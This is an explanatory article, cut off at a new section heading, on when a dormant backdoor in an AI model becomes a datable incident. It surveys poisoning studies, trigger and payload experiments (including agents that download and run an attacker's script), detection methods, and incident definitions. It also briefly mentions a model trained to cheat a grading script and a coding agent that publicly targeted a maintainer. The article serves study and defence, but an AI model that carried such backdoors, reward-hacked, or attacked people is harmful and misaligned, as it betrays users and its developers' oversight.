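# When a dormant backdoor in an AI model becomes an incident: insertion, discovery or activation

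## What a dormant backdoor is and which dates it leaves behind

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately trained into an AI model and that appears only when the model's input contains a particular text or circumstance, called the trigger. What the model then does is called the payload. Backdoors usually get into a model through poisoning, in which an attacker places harmful material in a developer's training data or tampers with the training in some other way. Months can pass between the poisoning and the first appearance of the trigger in real use, and the trigger may never appear. A hidden backdoor therefore has no obvious date, which is awkward for anyone who keeps a register of AI incidents and for companies that have a duty to report them.

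### A harmless example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, explains the mechanism with a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model learns in training to answer Lima anyway. Khilar then poisons a fraction of the training examples by starting each with a trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and making its answer agree with the user's guess. This agreement is the payload. After training, the model still answers Lima to an ordinary question about Peru, but it answers Quito if the user starts with "Quartz ledger:" and guesses Quito.

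Researchers measure such a model by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, and by its accuracy on clean questions. A working backdoor in Khilar's set-up has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88.

Backdoor attacks are older than chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017. That year, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels, so that the resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an earlier example, a Trojan that Geigel hid in a neural network in 2013. Triggers have since become more varied, and can consist of several short strings scattered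 across a conversation, so that no single message contains the whole trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

A developer who tests Khilar's model on capital cities will find nothing wrong, because no sensible test question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Guessing the phrase is almost impossible. The model processes text in pieces called tokens. It has 49,152 of them and the phrase takes up four, so there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token sequences. The developer also doesn't know how long the phrase is or what misbehaviour to look for.

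Good behaviour on clean inputs is also part of what the attacker trains for. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) writes the aim as a single quantity to minimise, which in simplified notation is:

$$A(\theta) + \lambda B(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the numbers that make up the model. $A$ is the model's average error on ordinary prompts, measured against their proper answers, and $B$ is its average error on prompts with the trigger, measured against the answers the attacker wants. The first term penalises any change in ordinary behaviour, the second penalises any failure of the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An attacker who can only plant documents on the web can't choose this formula, but the effect is much the same, because the developer's own clean data trains the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts,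 as the first term would.

Vassilev and colleagues add that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. But how rare a trigger is depends on where the model is used. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing the word "anthropic" as a trigger. Few test sets would include such a path, but it could appear every day on one company's machines.

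Engineers had terms for this situation before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant until some input makes it produce an error, and calls an error latent while it is present but undetected. So "dormant" refers to activation and "latent" to detection, and either can happen without the other. The paper also counts Trojan horses and logic bombs as faults from the development stage onwards, before anything goes wrong for a user. A failure occurs only when the service that users receive departs from what it should be, and many errors never cause one.

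### The events that could supply a date

A complete history of a backdoor contains at least ten events to which someone could point and say that the incident happened then.

| Event | What happens | Who could date it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The attacker puts the poison where a data collector may find it | The attacker, perhaps the website's owner |
| Collection | A crawler or download copies the poison into a dataset | Whoever built or downloaded the dataset |
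| Training | The developer trains the model on that dataset | The developer |
| Release | The developer puts the model into use | Usually anyone |
| First trigger | The trigger appears in an input in real use | Whoever holds the logs, in hindsight |
| Payload | The model carries out the attacker's behaviour | Whoever holds the logs |
| Harm | Someone suffers a loss or injury from it | The victim, sometimes |
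| First suspicion | Someone responsible sees a sign of a backdoor | The investigator |
| Confirmation | A test or an analysis establishes it | The investigator |
| Report | Someone notifies an authority, a register or the public | Sender and recipient |

Insertion of the backdoor consists of planting, collection and training, and discovery consists of first suspicion and confirmation. Activation happens when the trigger appears in real use and the model produces the payload, whether or not harm follows. The latent period runs from insertion to discovery or activation, whichever comes first.

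None of these is as simple as a row in a table, partly because much of what attackers plant is never collected. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often poison aimed at web page comment sections would reach the final dataset by multiplying three probabilities: that a page carries comments (3.4%), that the comment survives text extraction (71.9%), and that it then passes the developer's filters (5.5%). The product is about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

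Planting and collection can also happen at different times. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways. Wikipedia's editors revert vandalism within minutes on average, but if an attacker edits an article just before a scheduled snapshot, the text stays in the copy that developers train on even after editors correct the article. Other datasets are only lists of web addresses, which each developer downloads separately. If an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and poisons its content, only developers who download afterwards get the poisoned version, so a single planting has several collection dates.

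A backdoor may not yet exist on the day the poison enters a dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on those lists never answered in German. When they mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael, but not when the prompt left him out. The poison was the same in both cases, and adding clean data completed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect across training stages. Their models rarely produced the payload after the first stage, and the backdoor emerged once clean fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) had taught the models the format of a conversation.

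Release adds a further delay. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data and June 9, 2026 as the release date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 and September 1, 2026. For an ordinary model, then, anything in the training data is at least two to four months old when the public can first use the model, and it may be years older.

Release doesn't always complete the process either. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models whose planted behaviour stays dormant until users fine-tune them on their own data. One such model inserted an advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers on release and in up to 65.3% after fine-tuning on harmless datasets. The fine-tuning activated the behaviour, as a trigger phrase does in other backdoors. Each user's copy therefore has its own activation date, which neither the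 attacker nor the original developer would know.

The first trigger, the payload and the harm can happen at different times, though they are often a single event and look like one in most accounts. A trigger can also have no effect. When Hu and colleagues embedded a rare string of characters in a task, their largest model produced the payload on only about a tenth of the prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Their payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a model could produce the payload in May, when the script does nothing, and again in August, when the script steals files.

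### Discovery before activation, after it, or without it

Someone can find a backdoor before it has ever done anything. Khilar's method examines the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without running the model. For the example above, it returned the word "ledger" as its top candidate. This is a suspicion until an auditor tries likely completions and the model starts agreeing that Quito is the capital of Peru. The payload appears in that test, but this doesn't count as activation because a test is not real use. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that runs the model and returns a ranked list of likely triggers, which are also suspicions until someone checks them.

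In other cases, activation comes before discovery, and somebody notices the backdoor only when its payload appears in real use. Investigators may then use poison forensics, a technique Vassilev and colleagues describe, to trace the attack from the deployed model back to the malicious examples in the training set. Because the earlier insertion becomes known last, the people keeping a register may have to decide whether to change an entry they have already dated from activation.

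A backdoor may also never be activated. The rare string in the study by Hu and colleagues does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the model will read it. If the attacker loses interest or is arrested, the backdoor can stay dormant for as long as the model is in service. It could still be activated by accident, since Microsoft's researchers found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often set a backdoor off too. If anyone can download the model, it is hard to establish that the backdoor was never activated, because no one holds the logs of all the copies. "Never activated" therefore usually means that no one knows of an activation.

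### Three candidate answers

A rule can date the incident from insertion, when the backdoor gets into the model, because from then on the model is no longer what its developer and users think it is. Later events, such as a scan or a theft, are then consequences of that one compromise. Insertion covers planting, collection and training, so the rule has to specify which of them counts.

If the incident is dated from discovery, it begins when someone responsible learns of the backdoor. That is the first day anyone can warn users, withdraw the model or open a case. The rule has to specify whether a first suspicion is enough or confirmation is required.

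The incident can be dated from activation, when the trigger appears in real use and the model produces the payload. On this view, the model has a dangerous defect before that day, but nothing has yet happened to anyone. If the trigger never appears, no incident occurs.

### Status, date and deadline

People who argue about these answers often mix three questions that should be kept separate: whether the backdoor is an incident at all; if it is, what date to record and how many incidents to count; and when someone must report it.

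Whether a backdoor counts as an AI incident depends mainly on whether anyone has been harmed. Most definitions require harm, and some also include near harm. Under these definitions, a backdoor that an auditor finds and removes before release may not count as an incident on any of its dates.

People compare cases by their dates and counts, which depend on whether a register lists attacks, compromised models or harmful events. Suppose three developers each train a model on the same poisoned dataset, and users trigger the payload a thousand times in total. A register of attacks would have one entry, a register of compromised models would have three, and a register of harmful events might have up to a thousand. The registers would also use different kinds of dates, without contradicting one another.

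The reporting clock, the period a rule allows for making a report, normally starts from something the person or company bound by the deadline can know, such as its own discovery of the problem. One case can therefore have three different dates, all correct. For example, a developer trains the poisoned model in March, the payload harms a customer in October, and the developer learns of the harm in November. The case becomes an incident in October, when the harm occurs, but a register that dates compromises from insertion lists it under March, and the reporting clock starts in November. If the clock had started in March, the deadline would have passed before the developer knew of the problem.

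## How incident definitions treat a backdoor that has done no harm

Suppose the developer who trained a poisoned model in March had found the backdoor in September, a month before the payload reached a customer. Nobody would have been harmed, and whether there would be an incident to date or report depends on the definition. Definitions written for AI policy mostly require that someone has suffered harm or come close to it, while those written for computer security cover interference with a system, which can happen long before anyone is harmed.

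### What each definition requires

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether harm has happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and some other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The paper defines an AI hazard in the same way, except that the harm "could plausibly" follow.

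They clarify that a near miss is a hazard, because it could have led to an incident, and that a hazard can lie in a system's design or training as well as its use. A backdoor is therefore a hazard from the day the developer trains it in, as long as its payload could plausibly cause one of the listed harms. Khilar's model, which gives the wrong capital of Peru, probably doesn't meet that condition, but a model that runs an attacker's script does. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's reporting framework, which has 29 criteria and covers both incidents and hazards.

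The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms involving AI. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an event that implicates an AI system in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. They define an issue as an alleged harm or near harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". A near miss can therefore be an incident in the database, while the OECD classes it only as a hazard.

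McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed adding a category for issues to the database after reports that failed the incident test had piled up in the review queue for two years. They took the idea from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of software flaws, which separates an event, such as a web server exposing private data, from a risk, such as a known flaw in the server's software. A dormant backdoor is closer to the flaw. McGregor and colleagues also wanted the category because a company may be more willing to disclose a problem if doing so doesn't presume that an incident has occurred.

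Oddly, the phrase "or be detected" means that if a payload has been stealing files unnoticed since May, the theft is an issue and becomes an incident only when someone detects it.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This is stricter than the OECD's definition because it covers only situations that could have led to a serious incident, a term from the AI Act that nearly always requires harm.

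Under the Code of Practice, a developer must reassess its safety framework if a near miss suggests that its model's risks are no longer acceptable. It must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if the near miss undermines the reasons given there for accepting those risks. Near misses in similar models count too, so a backdoor that one company finds can oblige a competitor to re-examine its own model.

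Security definitions depend much less on harm. Under wording that NIST takes from US federal law, an occurrence is an incident if, without lawful authority, it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. Integrity means roughly that nobody has improperly altered the system or information, so an attacker who inserts a backdoor into a model has damaged its integrity, whatever the model does afterwards. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), proposes two categories on this basis. One covers attacks on AI, such as data poisoning, and the other covers harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI.

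But security definitions differ on whether a backdoor can be an incident before anyone discovers it. One version of NIST's *security incident* entry requires only that an occurrence "potentially" jeopardizes a system, which is much broader than "imminently", so inserting a backdoor can be enough. NIST's *cybersecurity incident* entry is narrower. It requires someone to have determined that an event affected the organisation and calls for a response, so a backdoor that nobody has found can't meet it. Similarly, under ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard on managing security incidents, someone reports an event and someone then assesses whether it is an incident, according to the commentary site ISO27001security.

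### Four situations

The table applies these definitions to four situations. The entries follow from the wording of the definitions and are not rulings by the bodies that wrote them. The NIST column uses the "actually or imminently" version of the definition, and the Code of Practice column is for a payload that could have caused a serious incident.

| Situation | OECD | AI Incident Database | Code of Practice | NIST |
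|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's filter removes the poison before training | Hazard, as a near miss | At most an issue | Near miss | Incident if the poison reached stored data, otherwise arguable |
| The developer trains the backdoor in but removes it before release | Hazard | At most an issue | Near miss | Incident |
| An auditor finds the backdoor in a released model and knows of no activation | Hazard | Issue | Near miss, once the danger has passed | Incident |
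| The model meets the trigger and produces the payload, with no known harm | Hazard until someone shows harm | Issue or incident, depending on the payload and on what prevented harm | Near miss, or a serious incident if the payload caused a serious security breach | Incident, and perhaps a second one if the payload affected another system |

Poisoned text that a filter keeps out of training is the hardest case for the security definition. If the text has reached a dataset on the developer's servers, it has damaged that dataset's integrity, even though the filter protects the model. If the filter rejects the text on arrival, the developer's data and systems are unchanged. It is also unclear whether the attacker acted without lawful authority, since people may generally publish odd text on their own websites and the developer's crawler copies it.

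*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, follows another ISO standard in defining an attack as an attempt to alter, disable or steal an asset, among other things. Because an attempt is enough, poisoned data that is filtered out can be an attack whether or not it is an incident.

The case is clearer when the backdoor is removed before release. The attacker's change to the model is a security incident, but no user has encountered the backdoor. Atherton and McGregor presume that errors confined to testing are not incidents. They take the same view of an invented citation in a legal brief if the lawyer catches it before filing.

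The Code of Practice's wording, a serious incident that "ultimately did not" happen, suggests that the danger is over. But if thousands of people have already downloaded a released model, an audit doesn't end the danger. While those copies are still running, "continuing risk" is a more accurate description than "near miss".

Once the model has produced the payload, the classification depends on what the payload did. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules for security cases, unauthorised access, disclosure, manipulation or control can make a vulnerability an incident. If the payload runs an attacker's script, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, an editor could reasonably call that unauthorised control even if the script is empty and nobody loses anything. The attacker has still run a command on someone else's computer. An advertising phrase like the one Gloaguen and colleagues planted would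 probably remain an issue unless it misled someone and caused them a loss.

Harm from a backdoor may also be unknown because the evidence no longer exists. EU law requires certain AI logs to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up gradually. An incident as the OECD defines it could then have happened without anyone being able to show it.

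### Who stopped the poison

In the database, a failed attack can count as near harm. Atherton and McGregor require that the AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and that something external broke the chain. A built-in safeguard that works as designed usually doesn't qualify. For example, it is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. A voice-cloning scam is near harm if a bank employee stops the victim's transfer.

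Poison that the developer's own filter catches is therefore not near harm, since the filter did its job. Graf and colleagues estimated that most planted poison never reaches a dataset, so a database that recorded every failed attempt as near harm would consist almost entirely of failed attempts. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat every blocked probe as near harm.

Suppose an outside researcher finds the same poison in a public dataset and warns the developer, who deletes it the day before training starts. The case probably still fails the test, even though the intervention is external. The model doesn't exist yet, so it can't have helped to create a chain of events, and nobody could be harmed until the developer had trained and released it and the trigger had appeared. For attempted exploits, Atherton and McGregor also want a real target and documentary evidence that harm was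 credible, and poison in a dataset usually has no identifiable target. The poison caught by the filter and the poison found by the researcher would both be issues at most.

The researcher's independence matters more after release. For example, a company's coding assistant might use the backdoored model and be about to open a file in which an attacker has put the trigger. If an outside researcher warns the company in time, the event counts as near harm. If the assistant's own sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, blocks the payload, the event usually doesn't count, although the company was in much the same danger. A trigger that doesn't work may also count, because Atherton and McGregor accept a "failed step" in place of an intervention. Such failures could be common, since the rare string that Hu and colleagues tried usually had no effect on their largest model.

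It can be hard to tell what is external to an AI system, because Atherton and McGregor define the system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. An employee who checks training data every week looks like part of the safeguard, while one who finds the poison by accident looks more like the worker who cuts the power. An outside auditor under contract could be either. Editors may depart from the default rules, so two editors could reasonably disagree.

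The other definitions, including the one in the Code of Practice, don't depend on who stopped the attack. The OECD counts any event that could have led to an incident as a near miss. ISO27001security's examples of near misses include a worker spotting a phishing email and an infection by malware that doesn't work. The second example closely resembles a backdoor with a broken payload.

The database's rule makes it harder to find out how often attackers try to poison models. The better a developer's filters are, the fewer attempts against it will appear in a public record, and only the developer knows how many there were in total.

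### Whether a corrupted model is already a harm

Both the OECD and the database count harm to property, so people who think a dormant backdoor is already an incident can argue that it harms the model, which is valuable property. Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational losses to organisations as harm to property, and Atherton and McGregor include damage to intangible property. The model need not have been released, since Perset and Aranda accept that developing a system can cause harm before anyone uses it widely, for instance if training infringes copyright. On this view, the poisoned model was worth less from the day of insertion, just as a house with cracked foundations is worth less than its owner believes.

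One reply is that these definitions cover harm that an AI system causes, whereas someone who inserts a backdoor harms the system itself. Pustozerova and colleagues draw a general distinction between safety, which protects outsiders from the system, and security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Atherton and McGregor ask editors whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, but that question makes little sense when the harm is to the system.

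The OECD's wording is more open to the property argument because it covers harm that results from a system's development, which includes training on poisoned data. On this reading, the developer's own training run could have damaged the developer's property, but the model would then be both the cause of the harm and the thing harmed.

The cost of retraining is an actual loss of money, but the developer pays it only after someone finds the backdoor. If this cost makes the case an incident, only developers who audit their models will have incidents. Opponents of counting it as an incident can also argue that retraining, like a recall, is a response to a danger. Atherton and McGregor usually treat a recall as a response to earlier events, not as a new incident.

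Another argument is based on integrity. Users rely on a model to do what its developer trained it to do, and a backdoor gives an attacker some control over the model's behavior from the moment of insertion, even if the attacker never uses it. McGregor and colleagues discussed a comparable case in 2022. They had at least nine reports of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but no known misidentification of a Palestinian. They could wait for a misidentification or treat the system's existence as already affecting Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. They proposed keeping such reports in the database as issues so that the potential harm would at least be on record. The comparison is imperfect because a checkpoint system affects the people who pass through it every day, while a dormant backdoor affects nobody.

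The opposing view is that a backdoor is only a risk until it has consequences. While it is dormant, users get essentially the same answers a clean model would give, and if the trigger never appears, none of them will be worse off. Avižienis and colleagues' distinction between a fault and a failure supports this view. If a hidden defect counts as an incident, it is also hard to see why every unpatched software flaw wouldn't.

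Defenders of the integrity argument can fairly answer this last point by noting that somebody put the backdoor there on purpose. Unlike a weak lock, a secretly copied house key means that a burglar has already acted against the owner, even if he never comes back.

The answer shows that something happened, but not that it was a harm. The usual NIST definition doesn't require harm. Lost integrity is enough for a security incident, which is a reason to investigate and contain the problem. Raunak and Cihon require harm only for their other category. One backdoor can therefore be both a security incident and an AI hazard.

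The dispute matters in practice mainly where a rule depends on the word "harm" alone. In those cases the narrower reading seems better, at least for the OECD's text. Perset and Aranda explicitly include elements of a system's training among the hazards, and a poisoned model could hardly be just a hazard if every corrupted model were already damaged property.

### A test on ten cases

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether rules of this kind catch the cases they should. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates in AI regulation, incident databases and older systems in fields such as health and finance, and arranged them in a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs international attention. The flowchart classifies each case as "escalate" (it needs international coordination), "alert" (it calls for support or shared information)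 or "discard".

They then took ten cases through the flowchart. For each one, they asked whether it would have escalated, at which criterion, and based on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

Five of the cases escalated:

- an espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group that used Anthropic's Claude Code
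- the mass production of non-consensual sexualised images with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a cluster of Russian influence campaigns
- data poisoning by the Pravda network

Two cases ended as alerts: an exposed database at the AI agent platform Moltbook, and a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The flowchart discarded an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement, military targeting systems that fell outside its scope, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

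The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published disinformation so that AI developers would train on it. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. This is the only poisoning case in the test, and it reveals little about dormant backdoors because it had no trigger and the false claims appeared in answers where an auditor could count them.

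Moltbook is a closer parallel. Researchers got into its database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm 2 to 3 and the potential harm 4 to 5, on a scale where 4 is severe and 5 is catastrophic. The case qualified as an alert under their near-miss criterion, which covers closely averted incidents that reveal a failure mode affecting other systems or jurisdictions. A backdoor that an auditor finds in a widely downloaded model would plausibly meet this criterion, but one that a developer removes before release might not, unless other developers had trained on the same data.

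Gomez and colleagues also argue that some events should be escalated before any harm occurs, and criticise the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 for mostly requiring harm first. The events they list are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of developer control. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any occurrence of smallpox, whatever the number of cases. They give three conditions that together justify early escalation: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm if nobody acts, and no single party who can see both the danger and the harm.

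A dormant backdoor often meets the visibility condition, because the auditor knows about it while the harm would occur on the computer of a user who doesn't. The probability of severe harm depends on the payload and the attacker's intentions. The time left to intervene is usually unknown, since the trigger could appear tomorrow or never. A backdoor that will sabotage a power grid on a known date next week would meet all three conditions, but one that inserts advertising would not, so the conditions support early escalation of only some backdoors. Counting every backdoor as a loss of developer control would stretch a list that Gomez and colleagues meant to be narrow.

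Gomez and colleagues scored only ten cases, and they accept that other assessors might judge them differently. Two cases, one involving sexualised images and the other psychological harm, show how much room there is for disagreement. Both escalated at a step that requires severity level 4, after the assessors had grouped many smaller harms together, but neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale. The framework also leaves out the delay before anyone detects an incident, which is much of what makes a backdoor difficult to assess. Gomez and colleagues regard that delay as a property of the monitoring rather than of the incident.

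### Event or condition

Gomez and colleagues found that rules built for discrete events work badly for "standing conditions", which are low-severity harms that continue across a large population without a clear start or finish. Their main example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If this counts as a trigger, the trigger is always met, and if it doesn't, nobody responds to the harm. They recommend setting a tolerable level of harm and acting when it is exceeded, as banks do with fraud losses.

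Like a standing condition, a dormant backdoor can persist, possibly for years, without any visible event. But they reserve that term for harm that is already occurring, so a dormant backdoor doesn't qualify. Their remedy of monitoring for an abnormal rise in harm doesn't carry over either, because a dormant backdoor causes no harm for a monitor to detect before activation.

A dormant backdoor is more accurately described as a condition that an event has created. The attacker plants the poisoned data and the developer trains on it on particular days, but the resulting backdoor persists as a property of the model's weights. Avižienis and colleagues would call it a dormant fault.

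Incident definitions differ in how much of a dormant backdoor's history they cover. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event for an incident and classify vulnerabilities as issues. NIST usually defines an incident as an occurrence, which fits the tampering better than the dormant months that follow. The OECD's word "circumstance" can cover those months too. So can a definition in NIST's glossary, taken from the systems engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which includes a condition or situation as well as an event.

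The definition affects when an incident ends as well as when it starts. If the incident is the tampering, it ends when the developer finishes training, whether or not anyone knows about it. If the incident is the backdoor's presence in the model, it lasts as long as anyone is running a copy that still contains the backdoor. A developer who withdraws the model from its own service ends the incident there, but not on the computers of people who have already downloaded the model.

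## Experiments on how backdoors lie dormant, fire and are found

Researchers who backdoor their own models know the trigger, the payload and the contents of every training stage, so they can test after each stage whether the backdoor works yet. Nobody can do this during a real attack. Their experiments give some idea of when a backdoor forms, how often it activates and how likely an auditor is to find it.

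### From poisoned web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch on the open Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, used about 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison. The later training, all of it clean, consisted of fine-tuning on conversations and commands, training on preferences between safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents that carry out requests by writing commands for a computer's terminal.

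The payload was the command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing "anthropic", which came up naturally in the user's request. The other was a rare string of characters inside a pasted snippet, such as a chat message or part of a log. Hu and colleagues wrote about 1,000 test prompts for each trigger and ran each one 32 times.

They reported two success rates. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which the payload appeared in at least one of the 32 runs. Pass@1 is the share of single runs in which it appeared. The table gives both for the largest model at the end of training, with the range over three separately trained copies.

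| Trigger | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |
| Rare string | 10.5% (3.8 to 20.0) | 1.8% (0.2 to 4.0) |

Pass@32 matters most to an attacker who can try many times, but estimating when a backdoor will first activate requires Pass@1, because it gives the chance for a single request.

The two rates also show that repeated tries at one prompt are not independent. If they were, a 1.8% chance of success on each run would give at least one success in 32 runs for roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. An attacker whose first few tries fail would therefore do better to change the task than to repeat it.

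Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file path, Pass@32 was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this.

Without a trigger, the trained agents almost never produced the payload. It appeared in none of their answers to a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and in at most 0.06% of their answers to the test tasks with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never produced it. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so a developer would have had no reason to look further.

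Even so, a rate of 0.06% would produce 600 payloads per million such requests. These wouldn't strictly be activations, since no trigger was present, but the effect on a user whose computer ran the script would be the same.

All these rates count commands that the model wrote, whether or not any computer ran them. Hu and colleagues used another AI model to check a sample, and it classified 98.5% of the file-path payloads and 93.7% of the rare-string payloads as commands that would work if someone pasted them into a terminal.

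### No single date of insertion

Most of the models barely showed the backdoor after pretraining, although all the poison was in the pretraining data. For the largest model and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.4% after pretraining and 13.1% after the first round of clean fine-tuning. For the middle model and the file path, it rose from 2.9% to 55.9%. The two later stages had little effect.

The largest model with the file path was less consistent. Its three copies, which differed only in their random seeds, already averaged 30.2% after pretraining, but one scored 85.0% and the other two scored below 5%. After fine-tuning, all three scored above 80%. The backdoor therefore became usable at different stages even with the same recipe.

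A pretrained model may already associate the trigger with the payload but be unable to express this until fine-tuning teaches it the format of a conversation. Someone recording when the backdoor was inserted could reasonably choose pretraining, when the model learned the association, or fine-tuning, when the association began to affect its answers. If one company pretrained the model and another fine-tuned it, the first trained on the poisoned data, but the second made the backdoor work, using only clean data.

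Some attackers could plan for the victim's later fine-tuning. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, makes it part of the attack, whereas earlier research mostly treated clean fine-tuning as a defence.

The date of insertion is much clearer when an attacker edits the finished model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method called Lazarus that involves no training. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely used neurons to detect a trigger and force the model to output the attacker's command. The attacker needs access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account, and the storage system's records might show the time of the edit to the second. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

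### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers and the name Michael, the clean and poisoned lists were in the same fine-tuning set, so the backdoor depended on what else was in the mixture, not on a later training stage. They ruled out the simplest alternative, that the model just needed more training. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

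Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both a request for numbers and the name Michael, so these examples don't show which of the two goes with the German-speaking source. The model learns to associate the source with the request because it is the more prominent feature. In ordinary conversation nobody asks for lists of numbers, so the German never appears. Clean examples with the same kind of request but without Michael rule out the request, leaving the name as the feature that goes with the source.

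They express this as a formula for $L$, the fraction of the source's behaviour that the new model shows when a prompt contains the trigger:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the request and to the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to about 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. The experiment gave 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the agreement is a weak test of the formula.

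The effect also occurred when they trained a model on a more worrying behaviour, cheating a grading script. Each example included an instruction that the only goal was to pass the script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When a fifth of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under a normal one.

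The clean data usually has to resemble the poison for a model to learn the backdoor. The German disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. With enough poison, one model learned the backdoor without any clean data. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, on language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a small image classifier, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens in pretraining.

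A developer who buys a dataset and tests it on its own could therefore find nothing wrong, and the backdoor would appear only after a colleague merged the dataset with similar clean data. The purchase and the test would both predate the backdoor.

### How long backdoors last and how much poison they need

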